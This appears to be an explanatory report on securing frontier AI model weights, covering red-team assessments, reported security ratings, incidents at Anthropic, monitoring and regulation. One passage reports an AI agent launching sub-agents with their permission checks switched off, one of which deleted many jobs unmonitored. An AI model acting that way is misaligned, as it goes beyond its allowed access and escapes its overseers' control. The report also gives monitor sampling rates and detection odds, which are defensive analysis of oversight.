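The EU rules normally require a team of at least a manager and two testers. The attack must last at least 12 weeks, so the minimum effort is 36 person-weeks. RAND's OC3 attacker has ten professionals for several months. If that means four months, the total is about 170 person-weeks, nearly five times as much. An OC4 attacker, with 100 people for a year, has about 5,200. Leg-ups narrow the difference by saving the testers work that a stronger attacker would have done. They can't supply skills that the testers lack, such as finding an unknown flaw in a chip's firmware, so an SL4 or SL5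 claim has to rest on other evidence.

Slow campaigns don't fit into 12 weeks either. Ding's early uploads alone ran for about a year, and an exercise is even less able to reproduce a theft by an employee who waits two years after joining before copying anything. A developer can cover a little of this by leaving canaries in place between exercises and paying one tester to keep trying quietly all year, for a few hours a week.

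The agreed scope often leaves the largest gap in a red-team exercise. At Larkfield the testers could not bribe anyone or touch the cloud provider's machines, and they did not try to distil the model through thousands of fake accounts. A thief could do all of these. The ECB describes its tests as snapshots, not comprehensive assessments, and the scope is one reason. The assessor's report should list each excluded route, why it was left out, and any other check that covers it. At Larkfield the entry for the cloud provider would read "contract does not allow testing; no other check", which is itself a finding.

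## What assessments have found, and who requires them

Real AI companies rarely publish results as detailed as Larkfield's. Outsiders usually get a single rating, a company's description of its own controls or an account of an incident. Lawmakers have begun to require more, but so far they mostly require documents.

### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Neither Daily Sabah nor Free Press Journal (2026) says who the assessors were, when they did the work, what access they had or what method they used. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at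 Rand SL-3", but Free Press Journal doesn't connect her with the assessments.

A company can look good on paper and do badly in tests, as Larkfield did, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be weaker than their rating suggests if the assessors only read documents and checked settings. The rating is much better evidence if the assessors staged attacks. "Just below SL3" is also vague, since it could describe a company that lacks a few records or one with strong defences against hackers and weak ones against its own staff.

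According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic replied that countering state-backed attackers needs more investment, and that governments and companies have to protect the most powerful models together. OpenAI replied that model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. As ProtoThema reports them, neither reply disputes the rating or includes a figure an outsider could check, such as the share of staged thefts that security staff caught.

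The rating is consistent with what Anthropic has already conceded about sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods. The company again left both out of scope in its August 2026 risk report.

Other developers are hard to compare from what they publish. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various standards, including SP 800-53, RAND's levels and SOC 2, an auditing standard for service companies. The frameworks also differed in which model abilities would trigger tighter security and which controls would follow. A company can therefore meet its own framework and still be less secure than a competitor that has missed a stricter target.

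### What Anthropic's incidents reveal

The August report describes two incidents that are more informative than its list of controls. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data. But its detection was poor, because the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks and, as with Google and Ding, the useful warning came from outside.

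The other incident involved an AI agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, old instructions made the agent start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic was not monitoring the sub-agents or logging the AI use of the employee who had set the task. Staff found out only because one sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Quiet copying of files would have been much harder to notice. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. New controls would very likely have blocked the bypass, though monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

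Monitoring can cover only a small share of activity. Anthropic's main monitor reads a quarter of the potentially harmful actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If the monitor picks requests independently at the 0.2 per cent rate, it has about an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one of 100 suspicious requests from an agent.

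A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring part of this system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company considered none of the new weaknesses as severe as those it already knew about, which is only partly reassuring. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review of the whole report but had not.

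The report also describes how Anthropic tested its defences against distillation by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. Anthropic found that the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking skills, with mixed results in biology. It called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

### Promised improvements

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April because, it said, its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reports that it has cut the number of accounts with standing access, that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and that internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

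On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay could be longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January. It is unclear whether the assessments in the Financial Times report cover the new clusters.

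Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer this made the weights without knowing how serious the issues were, how many remain and how many lay on a route to the weights. Another measure he described is replacing outside software with code written in-house with Claude's help. That would close the kind of route that the Trivy attackers used, but fewer outsiders would examine the new code, and the security of the company's own build pipeline would matter even more.

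In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The same passage describes security as depending on its weakest link. By that reasoning, the unfinished items matter more than the share completed, and an assessor should ask which attack vectors they were meant to address.

The roadmap also records a change in the company's view of isolated networks, which it would probably need to defend against states. In May the company doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, which lacked matching physical security, to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The roadmap marks the goal "World-class internal red-teaming" as complete, but those tests targeted the filters that block biological weapons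 questions, so they are not evidence about weight theft.

### Attempts and thefts

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. The Financial Times report offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Companies can be overconfident because so few thefts are known. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met insiders from several leading developers and called some of their defences against espionage pitiful. One developer had inferred that nobody had stolen its model because no similar Chinese model had appeared, according to The Washington Times (2024). But a state that had stolen a model might well use it only for its own intelligence work, without releasing a product.

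Representative Ro Khanna sent letters in autumn 2026 asking for data on attempts to reach model weights. Such data could be very useful, but a count alone would be misleading, because a company that detects more attempts also reports more. A company should also give its detection rate in staged thefts. If it noticed ten real attempts in a year and its staff catch half of the staged ones, there were probably about 20 real attempts, and if they catch a tenth, there may have been 100. The true number could be higher if real attackers are harder to notice than the testers. It would also help to know how far each attacker got and whether staff or an outsider noticed first.

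### What the law asks for

The main rules differ in the kind of evidence they require.

| Rule | What a large developer has to do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Document |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Document |
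| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Audit |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | State which attackers its security should stop; adopt the listed measures or equivalents; arrange outside reviews and red-team tests as needed | Document, audit and test |

California's law requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it for failing to do so. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. It also counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results, so it wouldn't require a developer to report that a government had copied its model if nobody was hurt.

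The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. How much auditors learn about protection against theft will depend on whether they can test controls or only read records.

The EU code comes closest to a full assessment. Its measures include red-team tests, protections against insiders and a register of every place where a developer stores weights. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, shows what a signatory's framework might look like. It has separate headings for security measures, how well they work and independent outside assessors. An assessor can look for the same separation in a real framework, because a company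 may describe its measures at length and include nothing on whether they work.

Anthropic itself wants stricter rules. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish test results, a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months, and said that transparency alone is not enough. In November Amodei called for mandatory audits and tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for regulators to have the power to block a model's training or release. Anthropic would also have to pay to comply, but it may be able to do so more easily than smaller rivals.

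### When compliance improves security

The main argument for mandatory standards is that much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, and even less if it expects competitors to skimp. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should "be required to do a lot more". *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that disclosure rules are inadequate because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI abilities advance within months.

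Opponents reply that AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable asset, and that strict rules would slow American companies while Chinese competitors carried on. Mitch and colleagues take the second worry seriously, and add that heavy requirements may favour large companies over small ones. Rosen also expects that the measures needed against states, such as isolated systems and tighter limits on staff access, could slow development. The dispute depends largely on how much harm a stolen model could do to the public, and some delay is reasonable if that harm would be catastrophic.

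Mitch and colleagues compared American security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, electricity, payment cards and government contractors to see what makes compulsory security work. Independent checks made a clear difference. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own compliance, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked multi-factor login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

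Legal power also mattered. Standards for the North American electric grid were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the body that oversees the grid powers to enforce them. Nuclear regulators have more power, since a plant can't operate without a licence, which they can suspend or revoke. They also use companies' incident reports to decide where to inspect.

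Regimes turned into paperwork in several ways:

- **Too few inspectors.** The health rules cover more than a million organisations, and the department at one point had 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000 or so.
- **Weak tests.** Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment card companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates.
- **Old requirements.** The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years, and some sites no longer found it relevant. Its authority to enforce the chemical rules expired in 2023.
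- **Box-ticking.** One security expert told the researchers that detailed rules can lead organisations to assume they are secure once they have completed the steps.

The first of these problems would be smaller for AI. A regime for the most capable models might cover ten companies, so even 60 inspectors would provide six for each. It would be difficult to find inspectors who can judge whether a company's defences would withstand an attack by a state. Private auditors might also hesitate to fail a company when they have so few clients.

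Detailed rules are easy to check and leave little room for excuses, but they can encourage box-ticking. Rules that set a goal let each site choose how to meet it. For a university building that holds dangerous chemicals, for example, Mitch and colleagues say locks on the building make more sense than a fence round the campus. The security rules for chemical sites set 18 such goals, and each site wrote a plan for regulators to review. But this approach gives companies room to underinvest, and checking compliance depends on the inspector's judgement.

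To protect model weights, a regulator could require a few basics of every developer, such as an inventory of copies and phishing-resistant logins, and set a goal for the rest, such as stopping an OC3 red team from getting decoy weights out. The payment card rules already let companies substitute their own safeguards if they can show that these achieve the same objective. A staged theft would be better evidence of that than a written explanation.

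Mitch and colleagues describe four approaches for AI and give their own judgement of each.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government buys AI only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry body certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
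| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers could not establish which regimes protect best, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are. Their evidence is mostly about whether organisations adopted the required controls, which may or may not have prevented many breaches. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. The findings are therefore good evidence that self-certification fails to make organisations follow the rules, but weaker evidence that following the rules would prevent theft.

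### How much to publish

Publishing bad results can push companies to improve. American nuclear regulators post their enforcement actions online, and the health department lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a public page often called the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues think this pressure works best on companies that depend on public trust. It might be weaker for AI companies, because customers have little reason to leave if their chatbot still works after a theft. Governments and investors have more reason to react.

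Publishing too much detail would help attackers. Anthropic withheld known weaknesses in its monitoring from the public August report, partly to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This is sensible because the monitoring is meant to catch AI models as well as people. Redaction protects less against human insiders, because Anthropic shares the full version of its roadmap, which is also redacted for the public, with every full-time employee, its board and its trust. This lets staff hold the company to its promises, but it also gives any dishonest employee access to the redacted details.

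In December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, but withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

A company could publish security assessments in a similar way. The public version would name the assessor and list the dates, the assets and sites covered, the type of attacker imitated, the number of staged attempts and successes, and the attack routes not tested. It would omit which control failed and how. A result such as "Testers read the decoy in 4 of 20 attempts" might encourage a thief, but it doesn't reveal how the testers got in. A leading state would probably find the weakness anyway, but a criminal gang might gain more from the published result, so the company should fix the weakness and have it retested before publishing.

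Voluntary publication also penalises candour. Critics can quote Anthropic's admissions about insiders and gaps in monitoring, but they have less to quote from a competitor that publishes less. The August report moderately reassured thezvi, who assumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Readers would not have to make that assumption if every large developer had to give a regulator the full assessment and the assessor wrote the public summary.
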